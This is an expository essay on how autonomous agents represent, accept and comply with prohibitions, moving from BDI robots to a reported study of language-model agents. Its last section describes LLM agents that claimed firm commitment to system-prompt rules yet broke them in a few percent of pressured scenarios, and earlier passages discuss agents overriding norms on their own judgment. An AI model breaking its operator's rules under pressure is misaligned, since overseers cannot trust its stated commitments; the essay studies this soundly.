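# Do Machine-Enforced Prohibitions Make Autonomous Agents Reliably Compliant?

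## What norms are and why agents are given them

An autonomous agent is a computer program, or a machine controlled by one, that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, without a person approving each step. Examples include warehouse robots and software that buys and sells on its owner's behalf. A system in which several such agents act and affect one another is called a multi-agent system. Designers want the agents to have enough freedom to cope with unforeseen circumstances, but they also want the system as a whole to behave in an orderly way. For some thirty years, researchers have tried to reconcile these aims by borrowing the idea of norms from human societies. Norms are explicit statements that an agent must, or must not, perform an action or bring about a state. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) surveys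 this field and stresses that norms belong to social reality, like money or ownership, and so place no physical constraint on anyone.

A cleaning robot in an office building must not enter the archive while classified documents are there. Someone writes this rule in machine-readable form, and the robot's software applies it. Whether the building's security officer can count on the robot to stay out depends a good deal on how the robot makes decisions.

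### How a BDI agent decides

Much of the research on norms assumes a BDI agent, whose program has data structures called beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs record how things stand. Its desires, or goals, are the states it seeks to bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted for doing so.

The plans come from a plan library, a stored set that a programmer wrote before the agent started running. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, explain why. Working out a plan from first principles takes so much computation that an agent under tight time limits may not manage it, so many designers prepare the plans in advance and leave the agent only the choice among them. The Procedural Reasoning System of 1987 did this, and in 1996 Anand Rao distilled its main features into a small logic-based programming language,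 AgentSpeak. A plan for the cleaning robot might look like this in AgentSpeak:

```
+!clean(Room) : dirty(Room) & battery(charged)
    <- !at(Room);
       vacuum(Room).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, the event that the plan responds to. The exclamation mark denotes a goal to achieve and the plus sign denotes its addition, so this plan becomes relevant when the robot acquires the goal of cleaning some room. (`Room` is capitalized because it is a variable.) The part between the colon and the arrow is the context condition, which must match the robot's current beliefs before the plan counts as an option. Here, the robot must believe that the room is dirty and the battery has charge. The part after the arrow is the body. Its first line, `!at(Room)`, is a subgoal, and the robot needs another plan from the library to achieve it, probably one that contains the action of entering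 the room. The second line is an action that the robot performs directly. Entering is not written in this plan, but the robot has to enter the room to carry it out.

The agent works through its plan library in a loop. Dignum, Morley and colleagues give pseudocode for it in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, and the robot's version goes roughly as follows. A sensor reports dust in room 12. The robot adds the belief that room 12 is dirty, and this change joins a queue of events. The interpreter, the program that runs the loop, takes an event from the queue and collects every plan whose trigger matches it and whose context condition the robot believes to be true. It chooses one of these plans, adds it to the intentions, and executes a step. Then it checks for new external events, drops any goals that the robot has achieved or can no longer achieve, and starts again. The basic model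 doesn't specify how to choose when several plans qualify. Working systems use numerical weights, preference orderings or fixed strategies, and Dignum and colleagues propose that norms should also influence the choice.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

An obligation is a norm that requires an agent to do something or bring something about, a prohibition requires it to refrain, and a permission allows it to act. Most norms of practical interest hold only some of the time, so they have an activation condition, which puts the norm in force when it becomes true, and an expiration condition, which ends the norm's force when it becomes true. For the archive, the norm takes effect when the classified documents arrive and expires when they are removed.

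In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues write norms in a five-part format from the social scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. The format records whom the norm addresses, whether it is a "must", "must not" or "may", what it is about, when it applies, and what follows a breach. In this format, the archive norm is that the building's cleaning robots must not enter the archive while classified documents are there, or else the operator takes the robot out of service. The last part is usually another norm, since someone has to take the robot out of service and might fail to. That norm can have its own sanction, and Winikoff and colleagues observe that the series stops only at a punishment that someone can force on the violator.

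They leave permissions out of their method because a permission does not constrain behaviour. That is reasonable for a single rule-giver, but less so where several have authority over the same agent, because a permission from one can limit what another can later prohibit. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, recount the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin's example of a king who appoints a minister to make law but does not let him alter the king's own commands and permissions. If the king has permitted hunting on Saturdays and the minister then bans it for the whole week, the ban has no effect on Saturday.

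Researchers define "norm" differently. Dignum and colleagues reserve the word for standards that carry no direct punishment, such as the habit in some offices of starting at nine because it makes meetings easier to plan. If workers lose wages for being late, they call the rule an obligation. Winikoff and colleagues count both as norms, and add that work on multi-agent systems usually concerns explicit norms that someone has engineered into the system. The archive rule is an engineered norm of this kind.

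A prohibition can forbid an action or a state, and the difference matters a great deal for a machine. "Do not enter the archive" forbids an action, so the robot only has to recognise one of the actions it can perform. "Do not be in the archive" forbids a state, which the robot can end up in without entering, for example if it is already vacuuming there when a clerk wheels the documents in. To obey a ban on a state, an agent must work out whether a course of action will lead to that state before it commits to the action. Winikoff and colleagues note that BDI platforms do not provide this kind of look-ahead. They suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state instead, so that "do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "if you have no ticket, do not board". They call this a pragmatic solution that often works, but concede that the two rules are not the same in theory.

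### Blocking a violation and punishing it

There are two broad ways to get agents to observe a norm, regimentation and regulation. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with first drawing this distinction in this technical setting. Regimentation makes a violation impossible by blocking the actions that would lead to it. Noriega and colleagues remark that a constraint an agent cannot break seems more like a law of physics than a norm. Regulation leaves agents able to violate the norm but aims to have them choose not to, usually through sanctions, which are penalties the system imposes on an agent after detecting a violation.

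In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues built a small programming language that can either penalize a violation or prevent it, and their example of a railway station does each once. The programmer lists the facts of the station, the effects of each action, and rules stating which situations count as violations. A passenger can walk onto the platform without a ticket, but this is a violation, and a sanction rule imposes a fine of 10 euros. Being on the train without a ticket is a special violation, represented by a marker that must never become true. When a passenger tries to board, the system first computes the state that would result and applies the rules to it. If the marker would become true, as it would for a passenger without a ticket, the system refuses the action.

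This check easily handles a ban on a state, because the system itself determines how each action changes the station and so can look one step ahead. It also requires nothing from the passenger, and Dastani and colleagues do not assume that agents can reason about norms. They do assume that the system observes every action, which is a strong assumption outside a simulation. Fines are also much less useful if agents cannot reason about norms, since a passenger program that ignores fines will pay one every morning without changing its behavior.

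Grossi and colleagues put the two mechanisms into a common notation. They write the content of a norm as

`pre → [a] viol`

which reads: whenever the condition *pre* holds, doing action *a* leads to a violation. They then picture everything that could happen in the system as a tree whose branches are actions. Regimentation deletes every branch for *a* that starts where *pre* holds and ends in a violation. Sanctions leave the branch in place and lower the payoff at its end, until a rational agent has no reason to take it. In their worked example the forbidden move starts out as the more profitable one, so without some such change a self-interested agent will make it.

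On a purely utilitarian view, a sanction makes an agent obey when *p* × *s* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability of getting caught, *s* is the size of the punishment and *c* is the cost of obeying. If the fine is 10 euros and a ticket costs 3, inspectors have to catch more than three in ten fare-dodgers. Dignum and colleagues give this condition but add that people in a decent society also hold to a norm that one should meet one's obligations, whatever the odds of detection. An artificial agent has that further motive only if its designers supply it.

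Some norms cannot be regimented. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a library's rule that borrowers return books within two weeks. A gate can stop a person from doing something, but it cannot make anyone bring a book back. According to Noriega and colleagues, a computer system can regiment only what it controls. A bank can make it impossible for an account to go into overdraft, because the account exists inside its computers, but it can only regulate whether a customer writes a cheque for more than the account holds. The building can regiment the archive rule if it controls the lock on the archive door. If the door stands open, it can only detect that the robot has gone in and respond.

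Grossi and colleagues also describe letting an action go ahead, checking its condition afterwards, and reversing the action if the condition fails, much as a database rolls back a faulty update. This works less well for an archive than for a database, because sending the robot back to the corridor does not recall what its camera has already transmitted.

The common view is that regimentation makes a system more predictable than sanctions do, but less flexible and efficient. It also holds that sanctions work better when a rule's designer cannot foresee every situation, because the agent can still break the rule where following it would be senseless. Grossi and colleagues report these as common assumptions and add that researchers have rarely studied them formally.

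### Why state a rule that one could build in

A programmer could keep the robot out of the archive without a norm by deleting the archive from its map. This approach, called hard-wiring, is easy to implement and dependable as long as nothing changes.

Dignum and colleagues give two reasons against enforcing a norm by deleting the archive from the robot's map. Circumstances change, and a norm may become obsolete or need amendment. Once the archive's documents are shredded, a robot without the archive on its map will still never clean the room. Agents also meet agents from other systems that follow different norms. If the cleaning contractor lends the robot to a second building, where the archive is open but the laboratory is off limits, the robot will skip the archive and could enter the laboratory. An explicit norm can be changed without changing the robot's plans.

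The security officer can also read a stated rule, see whom it addresses and when it applies, and revoke it without a programmer. Noriega and colleagues treat revocation as an ordinary stage in the life of a regulation, and allow for higher-level norms that govern how existing norms may be changed. Grossi and colleagues separate a norm from the means of securing compliance with it, so if fines do not work, a designer can install a gate without changing the norm.

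These benefits depend on what "explicit" means. Grossi and colleagues report a strong reading, in which the running system itself contains the norm, and a weak one, in which only the designers' specification does. Under the weak reading, the robot with the doctored map might count as norm-governed, because its designers wrote down somewhere that it must stay out. The case for flexibility requires the strong reading, because an agent can only reason about a rule it represents in some way.

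Flexibility also lets agents break norms, however, and much of the field accepts this on purpose. Dignum and colleagues reject using norms as a simple filter on an agent's goals, because the agent would then always obey where it could. They want the agent to have reasons for deciding to obey. Winikoff and colleagues require that an agent be able to break a norm knowingly, and cite the people who went out during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they had to see their families. Such an agent may even treat a norm as an obstacle to get around. Dignum and colleagues imagine one that leaves the country to escape a burdensome obligation. Stating a norm therefore does not by itself secure compliance, meaning conduct that satisfies the norm while it is in force. Grossi and colleagues call the task of getting agents to comply with the norms a designer has specified the norm implementation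 problem.

### The claim as a series of premises

The claim under test is that a prohibition, once a machine applies it, makes an agent's conduct reliably compliant. Spelled out for the robot and the archive, it rests on these premises:

1. The norm binds at the right times. The ban takes hold when the documents arrive and lapses when they leave, and the robot's beliefs about both agree with the facts.
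2. The agent accepts the norm. The robot takes it on as a rule it will act by, which is more than having a record that the rule exists.
3. Acceptance changes the agent's plans. One method is plan suppression, which makes a plan unavailable for selection while the prohibition is in force.
4. The changed plans exclude the forbidden result. No remaining plan, and no combination of remaining plans, takes the robot into the archive.
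5. Other norms do not undo the change. An obligation to clean every room by six o'clock, for instance, does not send the robot back in.
6. The agent has no overriding reason to violate the norm, or something outside the agent blocks the violation. The outside block may be a guard, a mechanism that decides from the history so far which next steps are allowed.

Several of these correspond to failures that Dignum and colleagues list. An agent may fail to follow a norm because the norm does not currently apply, the agent has not adopted it, it conflicts with other norms or existing intentions, or the agent judges that following it would defeat the norm's purpose. They do not address non-adoption or the last of these reasons. Grossi and colleagues also set aside the question of acceptance, so neither framework can show that an agent will adopt a norm.

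Reliable compliance is a demanding standard because all six premises must hold at once. If each held 95 times in 100, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 74 times in 100. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so this figure only illustrates how small gaps add up.

An outside block can relieve the agent of most of this burden. In Dastani and colleagues' example, the railway system keeps passengers without tickets off the train whether or not they accept the rule or have changed their plans. The block must still work at the right times, cover every way in, and apply the right rule when two conflict.

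A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model that can call software tools. Unlike the robot, it has no fixed library of plans, so a prohibition cannot work by removing the plans that violate it.

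## When a prohibition is in force

To stay out of the archive at the right times, the robot needs to know when the ban starts and when it ends. Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck (2009), in *Norm-Based Behaviour Modification in BDI Agents*, write a norm in three parts:

```
norm(Activation, Expiration, Norm)
```

The third part is the obligation or prohibition itself. Their example is driving in Britain, where the rule about which side of the road to use binds a driver from arrival until departure. The archive ban fits the same form:

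```
norm(delivered(documents, archive),
     removed(documents, archive),
     prohibition(enter(archive)))
```

Meneguzzi and Luck built a method on this form. As Winikoff and colleagues summarize it, an agent adds goals to meet its obligations and suppresses plans that would violate its prohibitions. Both changes depend on the agent getting the two conditions right.

### The source of the format in electronic contracts

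Meneguzzi and Luck adapted the format from research on contracts that software can monitor. *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments* (Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues, 2008) describes a norm with five parts: a type, an activation condition, a condition that the agent must maintain or achieve, an expiration condition, and the agents it addresses. There is no separate type for prohibitions, because a designer can write a prohibition as an obligation with a negated goal. For example, "do not be in the archive" becomes "see to it that you are not in the archive".

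In their model, once the activation condition becomes true, the norm stays in force until the expiration condition holds, even if the activation condition becomes false in the meantime. If a courier standing at the door with a crate activates the archive ban, the ban continues after the courier leaves. Alechina, Dastani and Logan use much the same life cycle in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, where a conditional norm takes effect when its condition becomes true and binds the agent until the system reaches a state that satisfies a deadline condition.

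Oren and colleagues also distinguish an abstract norm, which may contain variables, from its instances, which the software creates by filling in the variables. For example, a clause about `Car` in a repair contract yields a separate obligation for each car that arrives. In the archive, suppose crate 7 arrives on Monday and crate 8 on Tuesday, and a courier collects crate 7 on Wednesday. If the ban mentions only "documents", the robot may treat Wednesday's collection as ending the whole ban. If the ban uses a variable `Crate`, each crate has its own instance, and the collection ends only the one for crate 7.

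### Four possibilities when the agent accepts the norm

An agent may accept a norm before or after its activation condition has come true, and before or after its expiration condition has. Meneguzzi and Luck therefore distinguish four combinations, which apply to a prohibition as follows.

| Activation condition | Expiration condition | Status of the norm | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
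| False | False | Not yet in force | Leave its plans alone, watch for activation, and then for expiration |
| True | False | In force | Suppress the offending plans at once and watch for expiration |
| False | True | Over before it began | Nothing |
| True | True | Already over | Nothing |

The two "nothing" entries rely on the simplifying assumption that once a condition becomes true, it stays true. The agent then has at most two changes to watch for, and each happens once. Without this assumption, an agent could not safely forget the norm when it finds the expiration condition true, because the condition might become false again and the ban would resume.

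The assumption restricts how a designer can word the conditions. Suppose the expiration condition of the driving rule is "not in Britain". If a driver accepts the rule in Calais, the condition is already true, so the driver discards the rule and arrives in Dover with no rule about which side to drive on. The archive ban fails in the same way if its expiration condition is "no documents in the archive" and the robot accepts it while the archive is empty.

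Wording the conditions as past events avoids this, but the rule then covers only one visit. "The driver has left Britain after arriving" is false in Calais before the trip, but once it becomes true it stays true, even when the driver comes back the following summer. Oren and colleagues' model handles both trips better. Their software tests the expiration condition only for an instance that already exists, and in their account a norm can come into force again after it has expired.

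### Duties and bans that recur

One of Meneguzzi and Luck's own examples is a duty that falls at 8:00 every day until Christmas. The assumption that a condition stays true once it becomes true holds for the arrival of this year's Christmas, but "it is 8:00" is false a minute later and true again the next morning. An agent that treats it as permanently true will detect only one activation, on the first day.

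The problem is easier to see with a prohibition. Suppose the robot must not vacuum the lobby between 8:00 and 9:00 every day from 1 December until Christmas. This norm needs two expiration conditions, one for each morning's ban and one for the whole arrangement, but the triple has room for only one. If the designer uses Christmas, the ban starts at 8:00 on 1 December and runs without a break for 24 days. If the designer uses 9:00, the ban ends for good after the first hour.

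To handle a recurring norm, the agent therefore has to distinguish the standing rule from each morning's instance of it. Each time the trigger changes from false to true, it has to create a new instance with its own expiration time. It also needs a date after which it creates no more instances, and a record of which ones it complied with if anyone is going to audit it. A designer could use the plain triple instead by writing 24 separate norms, one per day, but only if the number of recurrences is known in advance, which it isn't for deliveries to an archive.

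A designer must also decide what happens if a norm's trigger recurs or persists while an instance of the norm is still running. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, compare two ways of telling people to leave a building within ten minutes. If an alarm gives the order and keeps ringing, the deadline should stay where it was, because otherwise nobody could miss it. If a person gives the order over a loudspeaker and repeats it two minutes later, the deadline arguably moves back by two minutes. Their framework lets the designer state which applies. One norm can block a later application of another norm or of itself, as with the alarm, or cancel an earlier one, as with the announcement. They also rule out an endless chain of postponements, since it would leave the obligation with no deadline.

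Their analysis concerns obligations. Prohibitions carry the opposite risk, because postponing the end of a ban makes it stricter. If a robot must stay out of a room for ten minutes after an alarm sounds, and only the first moment of ringing counts, the ban will lapse after ten minutes even if the alarm is still ringing. A designer who applied the alarm rule for obligations to prohibitions would therefore get the less safe option.

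### Judging the conditions by belief

The conditions discussed so far are either true or false, but a BDI agent can only test them against its beliefs, which come from sensors and messages. Criado, Argente and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reasoning about norms under uncertainty in dynamic environments* that earlier proposals for norm-aware agents assumed a deterministic environment that the agent perceives with certainty, whereas in practice agents rely on sensors and actuators under uncertainty.

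Suppose the robot learns about deliveries from the building's records, which a clerk updates by hand. A crate of classified documents reaches the archive at 10:00. At 10:04 the robot looks for work, finds that the archive is dirty, and checks its norms. It has no belief that documents have arrived, so the ban is not yet in force as far as it can tell, and it goes in at 10:05. The clerk logs the crate at 10:10. The robot has followed its procedure without a mistake and has been violating the norm for five minutes. The log entry doesn't put matters right, either. It activates a ban on entering, and the robot is already inside. (Even with an instant log, the agent would need a moment to change its plans.)

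An error about expiration can last longer. At 16:00 the clerk records that a courier has collected the crate, but the courier has gone to the wrong floor. The robot believes the record, treats the ban as over, and schedules a visit to the archive for 16:20. At 16:10 the clerk corrects the entry. If the robot assumed that a true condition stays true, it discarded the ban at 16:00 and the correction does not restore it. The robot then enters the archive at 16:20, even though it now correctly believes that there are classified documents inside.

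If the robot makes the opposite mistake, wrongly believing that documents have arrived or missing the news that they have left, it skips some cleaning but violates nothing, unless another norm obliges it to clean. Missing information is therefore dangerous at the start of a ban and mostly harmless at the end. In Oren and colleagues' formal definitions, a condition holds if the agent's information proves it, and otherwise counts as false, so the robot assumes that no ban applies until it learns of a delivery, and that the ban continues until it learns of the removal.

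A designer can shift this balance by making the norm depend on belief explicitly. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) defines a formal language (doxastic means "concerning belief") in which the condition of a prohibition can refer to what an agent believes or considers possible. Using `F` for "forbidden" and `B` for "the robot believes", two versions of the archive ban are:

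```
F(enter | B documents)
F(enter | ¬B ¬documents)
```

The upper formula requires the robot to stay out if it believes that documents are there. The lower one requires it to stay out unless it believes that they are not, so the ban applies whenever the robot considers their presence possible. This more cautious version would have prevented the 10:05 entry if the robot had no view about the archive at that moment. It does not help when the robot is confident but wrong, as it would be at 10:05 if it took the clerk's silence as proof that the archive was empty, or at 16:20 if it still trusted a false removal record. Its drawback is that the robot needs positive evidence of an empty archive before every cleaning. The logic does not allow a norm whose content is a belief, so a designer could not oblige the robot to know what is in the archive and would have to require something like an inspection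 instead.

Agents with different information can also disagree about whether a norm is in force. Oren and colleagues allow for this by having each agent keep its own account of the norms. These accounts may diverge when agents cannot observe everything, and the contract can specify whose account determines penalties. That account does not settle whether the robot complied, which depends on where the crate was. At 10:05 the archive was empty according to both the robot's beliefs and the building's records, so an auditor who compared the two at that moment would have found nothing wrong.

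### Deadlines measured from an action

A clock gives an agent a simpler way to know when a norm ends. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, use a format in which each norm has a type, a triggering action, a target action, a deadline and a penalty. Their agent plans for rescue workers after an earthquake, and one of its norms forbids building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks, at a cost of 5:

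```
⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩
```

The `f` stands for "forbidden". The 3 units start when the triggering action ends. If the agent starts `detectShock` at time 3 and the action takes 1 unit, it finishes at time 4 and the deadline is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The agent violates the norm if it starts to build at time 4, 5 or 6, but not at time 7.

Each time the agent performs the trigger, it creates a new instance of the prohibition with its own deadline. The plain triple does not keep track of these instances. If the agent detects another shock with an action that starts at time 5 and ends at time 6, the new instance runs from 6 to 9. The agent must now wait until time 9 to build. If it starts building at time 6, it violates both instances and incurs a penalty of 10.

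The format also removes one source of error about whether the norm is active, because the trigger is the agent's own action, which it can hardly fail to notice. But the norm then applies only when the agent detects a shock, so an agent that never looks for shocks can keep building during one without violating the norm as written. The formal rule is easier to follow but further from what the rescue workers presumably care about.

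When a prohibition has precise times, its designer must also decide what counts as a violation, a choice that is easy to miss with looser wording. Shams and colleagues define violation in two ways: the agent starts the forbidden action before the deadline, or it both starts and ends the action before the deadline. They apply the "starts" definition to the ban on building a shelter. Building one takes 4 units of time in their scenario and the ban lasts only 3, so no agent could ever violate it under the "starts and ends" definition. They use the "starts and ends" definition for a ban on blocking the main road, reasoning that the road is not blocked until the action finishes. Neither definition covers an action that began before the ban and is still going on.

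### Why an obligation needs a deadline

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give the example of a seller who must hand over a receipt once a buyer has paid. If the norm sets no deadline, nobody can ever say that the seller has violated it, because the seller could still provide the receipt later. In their notation, a norm consists of a trigger, a state to achieve, and a time allowed for achieving it. Setting that time to one day makes the receipt norm enforceable.

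Even then, a system may detect the violation late. If it checks every 15 minutes, a deadline can pass just after one check and go undetected until the next. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk suggest basing the longest gap between recorded states in their model on how often the organization's monitor actually checks.

A missed deadline need not end the obligation. Someone who owes money still owes it after the due date, but a wedding cake is no use after the wedding, so Hindriks and van Riemsdijk have the designer mark which obligations end at their deadlines. Oren and colleagues give the example of a garage that must repair a car within seven days. When it misses the deadline, it is in violation, which activates another norm obliging it to pay a fine. The garage pays and then repairs the car, at which point the original obligation is no longer violated and is treated as fulfilled in the model.

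This suits a contract, where late performance is still worth something and a penalty can grow for as long as the violation lasts, but it gives an odd result for a prohibition. Suppose the robot enters the archive at 11:00 and leaves at 11:10, and the prohibition expires at noon, when the documents are removed. Oren and colleagues count a norm as fulfilled if it is not violated at the moment it expires, so this prohibition counts as fulfilled because the robot is in the corridor at noon. An auditor would have to look back through the earlier states to find the violation. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's rule is better for secrets, since it keeps a recorded violation on the record in every later state.

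### Time limits and permanent bans

The robot violates a permanent ban on the archive the moment it enters, but its compliance is never final, because even after ten years outside it could still enter. If the ban has a deadline, the robot has complied if it stays out until then. Shams and colleagues assume that all deadlines fall before the agent's plan finishes, so by the end the agent has either complied with or violated every norm instance the plan triggered.

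A time limit also lets the agent reach its goal without breaking the norm. In the earthquake scenario, the agent gets 18 for organizing a survivors' camp, which requires a shelter. If that is its only goal and the site is otherwise ready, it gets 18 − 5 = 13 by building during the ban and the full 18 by waiting until time 7. If the ban were permanent, building would still bring 13 and never building would bring 0, so an agent that maximizes this score would always break the norm.

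The permanent ban is more dependable in its timing, though, because it has no conditions to misjudge. Neither of the clerk's errors could have let the robot in. But it also means nobody ever cleans the archive, even after the documents are gone.

How much a time limit helps depends on why the ban exists. A wet floor dries, so a ban on crossing it can safely end an hour after mopping. Classified documents are just as secret after four hours, and a ban that expired then might end with the crate still on the shelf. For the archive, a designer could make the ban end only when the records show a removal and at least four hours have passed since delivery. A false removal record would then do no harm if the clerk corrected it within those four hours.

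## What it means for an agent to accept a norm

Suppose the building's security officer sends the archive ban to the robot over the network. The robot perceives the norm when the message arrives and its software recognizes the content as a prohibition. It believes that the norm exists when it records that the building has such a rule. It accepts the norm when it takes the rule on as one it will act by, and it complies if it stays out while the documents are there. In the robot's memory, the first three might look like this:

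```
received(officer, prohibition(enter(archive)))
rule_of(building, prohibition(enter(archive)))
accepted(prohibition(enter(archive)))
```

Compliance has no entry, because it depends on where the robot goes.

The robot can have any of these lines without the one below it. If a visitor sends the message, the robot may recognize a prohibition and still conclude that the building has no such rule. If the officer sends it, the robot may record the rule as genuine but decline to follow it. A robot that has accepted the ban can still break it, as happened when the clerk logged a crate late. A robot can also comply with the archive ban without accepting it, for example by spending the whole day on its charger.

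Meneguzzi and Luck's method merges the second and third lines. An agent accepts a norm by adding it to its belief base, and the method leaves out how the agent decides whether to accept it. This does little harm if one owner writes all the robot's norms and controls every channel they arrive by. Otherwise, anyone who can get a norm into the robot's beliefs can bind it, including a visitor who tells it to stop cleaning the lobby. Merging the lines also rules out an agent that knows of a norm and rejects it. Such an agent still needs a belief about the norm, because otherwise it can't foresee that the operator will take it out of service for a breach.

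### How an agent might decide

In the late 1990s, Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum developed an account of how autonomous agents accept norms. On their view, an autonomous agent adopts a goal from outside, including one set by a norm, only if it sees that goal as a means to something it already wants. The robot would first need to believe that the archive ban is a norm, and then need a reason of its own to adopt it, such as keeping the cleaning contract. It would then have a goal of staying out, but could still weigh that goal against its others before forming an intention. Acceptance can also lapse when the reason for it does, so a robot that stays out for the sake of the contract has no motive to do so on the contract's last day.

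In *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, Criado, Argente and colleagues design an agent whose software separates knowing a norm from accepting it. One component acquires norms from messages or by observing what other agents do and what they are punished for. The agent's own goals play no part at this stage. A second component selects which of the currently applicable norms to obey. Criado and colleagues criticize an earlier system, EMIL, whose agents could discover norms for themselves but then obeyed every one.

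In this architecture, beliefs, desires and norms all carry a number between 0 and 1. When a norm becomes active, the agent gives it a strength, which with equal weights is

`strength = (activation + compliance) / 2`

The activation figure is the average of three numbers: how sure the agent is that the activation condition holds, how sure it is that the expiration condition does not, and how far it trusts the norm itself, for example because of the reputation of whoever announced it. The compliance figure reflects the agent's motives. For an egoist agent, it is 1 if the norm serves the agent's goals and 0 if it does not. (The published formula tests whether the agent desires the thing that the norm mentions, which suits an obligation. For a ban, the test has to be whether the agent gains by avoiding it.)

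Suppose the robot is 0.8 sure that documents have arrived and completely sure that nobody has removed them, and it gives the officer a reputation of 0.9. The activation figure is 0.9. The ban's strength is (0.9 + 1) / 2 = 0.95 if staying out serves one of the robot's goals, and (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45 if it doesn't. The egoist robot's lack of motive therefore more than halves the norm's strength but doesn't reduce it to zero.

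The agent next checks whether its norms and beliefs cohere. It builds a graph in which links with positive or negative weights connect norms to one another and to the beliefs that support them. It then divides the graph into an accepted and a rejected part, choosing the division that satisfies the greatest total weight of links. Only accepted norms affect the agent's desires. The agent also drops expired norms this way. As it becomes more certain that the documents are gone, the ban loses its support and can end up in the rejected part.

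When an agent accepts a prohibition, the prohibition becomes a negative desire, an aversion to the forbidden thing that is at least as strong as the norm. The agent also caps its positive desire for the same thing at 1 minus the aversion. Suppose the robot wants to be in the archive with strength 0.8, because the room is dirty, and has no prior aversion to it. A ban of strength 0.95 raises the aversion to 0.95 and lowers the desire to 0.05. A ban of strength 0.45 raises the aversion to 0.45 but lowers the desire only to 0.55, so the robot still wants to go in more than it wants to stay out. The ban passes the coherence check and changes the robot's desires in both cases, but in the second case the robot may well choose a plan that takes it into the archive.

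The outcome therefore depends on weights the designer must choose, and Criado and colleagues leave open how to choose them. They do not evaluate the architecture in this paper, and they call their treatment of internalization simplistic. Fuller theories, including later work by Conte, describe internalization as a series of steps that ends with the agent following a norm without outside enforcement. Turning a ban into an aversion captures one of those steps.

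### Checking a new norm against existing commitments

A new norm can be genuine and in force and still conflict with what the agent is already doing. Kollingbaum and Norman's 2003 agent architecture, NoA, checks a new norm against the norms the agent has already adopted. Tufiş and Ganascia, in *Normative rational agents*, extend the check to the agent's intentions. Their agent trusts the sender of a norm and stores the norm in a base of abstract norms, but they stress that the agent has not yet adhered to it. Once the agent believes the norm is in force, it creates an instance of the norm and checks whether that instance is consistent with its other active norms and its current intentions.

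An obligation is strongly consistent with the agent's commitments if every plan that would fulfill it fits them, weakly consistent if at least one does, and strongly inconsistent if none does. The matching definitions for prohibitions are not as easy to derive as Tufiş and Ganascia say, because an agent doesn't fulfill a ban by carrying out a plan. The robot would have to check whether any plan it has already adopted leads into the archive. If it is on its way to clean the archive when the ban arrives, the ban conflicts with its present intention.

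When there is no conflict, the agent adds a desire to avoid what the norm forbids. When there is a conflict, it compares the consequences of its possible actions and either internalizes the norm or breaks it.

Their example comes from "The Robot and the Baby", a short story by the computer scientist John McCarthy. A household robot, R781, has a built-in prohibition on loving human babies. A neglectful mother orders it to love her 23-month-old son, Travis, who is hungry and in danger of dying. In the robot's plan library, healing Travis requires feeding him, and feeding him requires loving him. The robot therefore has two consistent courses of action: to love, feed and heal Travis, or to refrain from loving him. It believes the consequences of the second would be worse, so it breaks the prohibition.

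The robot had accepted this prohibition about as firmly as such an agent can accept a norm. The prohibition was among its active norms from the start, and the robot already had a matching desire. Yet a single order was enough to make the robot reconsider it. That is the right result in the story, but the security officer would want to know which orders could make an agent reconsider the archive ban. Tufiş and Ganascia (2014), in *A Normative Extension for the BDI Agent Model*, report that they implemented the agent and this scenario in Jade and Jadex, two software platforms for building agents. They say that a quantitative evaluation is hard to imagine and offer the scenario as an illustration. It shows that such a decision can be programmed, but not how often the agent would decide well.

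### Asking a language model for its commitment

A programmer can check whether any of these agents has accepted a norm by looking in the right data structure, but a language-model agent has no such entry. Its operator typically puts the rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, and the obvious way to find out whether the agent accepts them is to ask it.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared what agents said they would do with what they then chose. They mainly wanted to know whether an agent behaves the same way after its operator replaces the underlying model but keeps its instructions and memories. They used 96 items, covering 12 regulated domains, from PACT, a benchmark of workplace compliance decisions. Each run had three turns. They first asked the agent how it would handle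 a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a scenario with several options, only some of which complied with the rules in its system prompt. Finally, they challenged its choice and recorded what it chose in reply. In three quarters of the items, the scenario itself added pressure, such as urgency, a manager's request or an argument that the rule had no force.

They tested three open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, in four configurations each. Each model ran all 96 items five times per configuration, for a total of 5,760 runs. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the agent's opening statement from 1 (no commitment to compliance) to 5 (absolute commitment) and judged whether the final choice was compliant.

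All 5,760 opening statements scored 4 or 5. In the baseline configuration, each agent also had a persona, which described it as an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and invented memories of three occasions when it had resisted pressure. The results were:

| Model | Average commitment (out of 5) | Final choices that broke the rules | 95% interval | Same, without persona and memories |
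|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 4.98 | 2.9% | 1.1–5.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 5.5% | 3.1–8.3% | about 7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 6.2% | 3.9–8.9% | about 6% |

Each model had about 480 baseline runs, so these percentages represent roughly 14 to 30 violations per model. The agents kept their word at least 93 times in 100, but small violation rates add up when an agent makes many decisions. Over 20 independent decisions as hard as these, an agent with a violation rate of 2.9% would have about a 45% chance of breaking a rule at least once, and an agent with a rate of 6.2% would have about a 72% chance.

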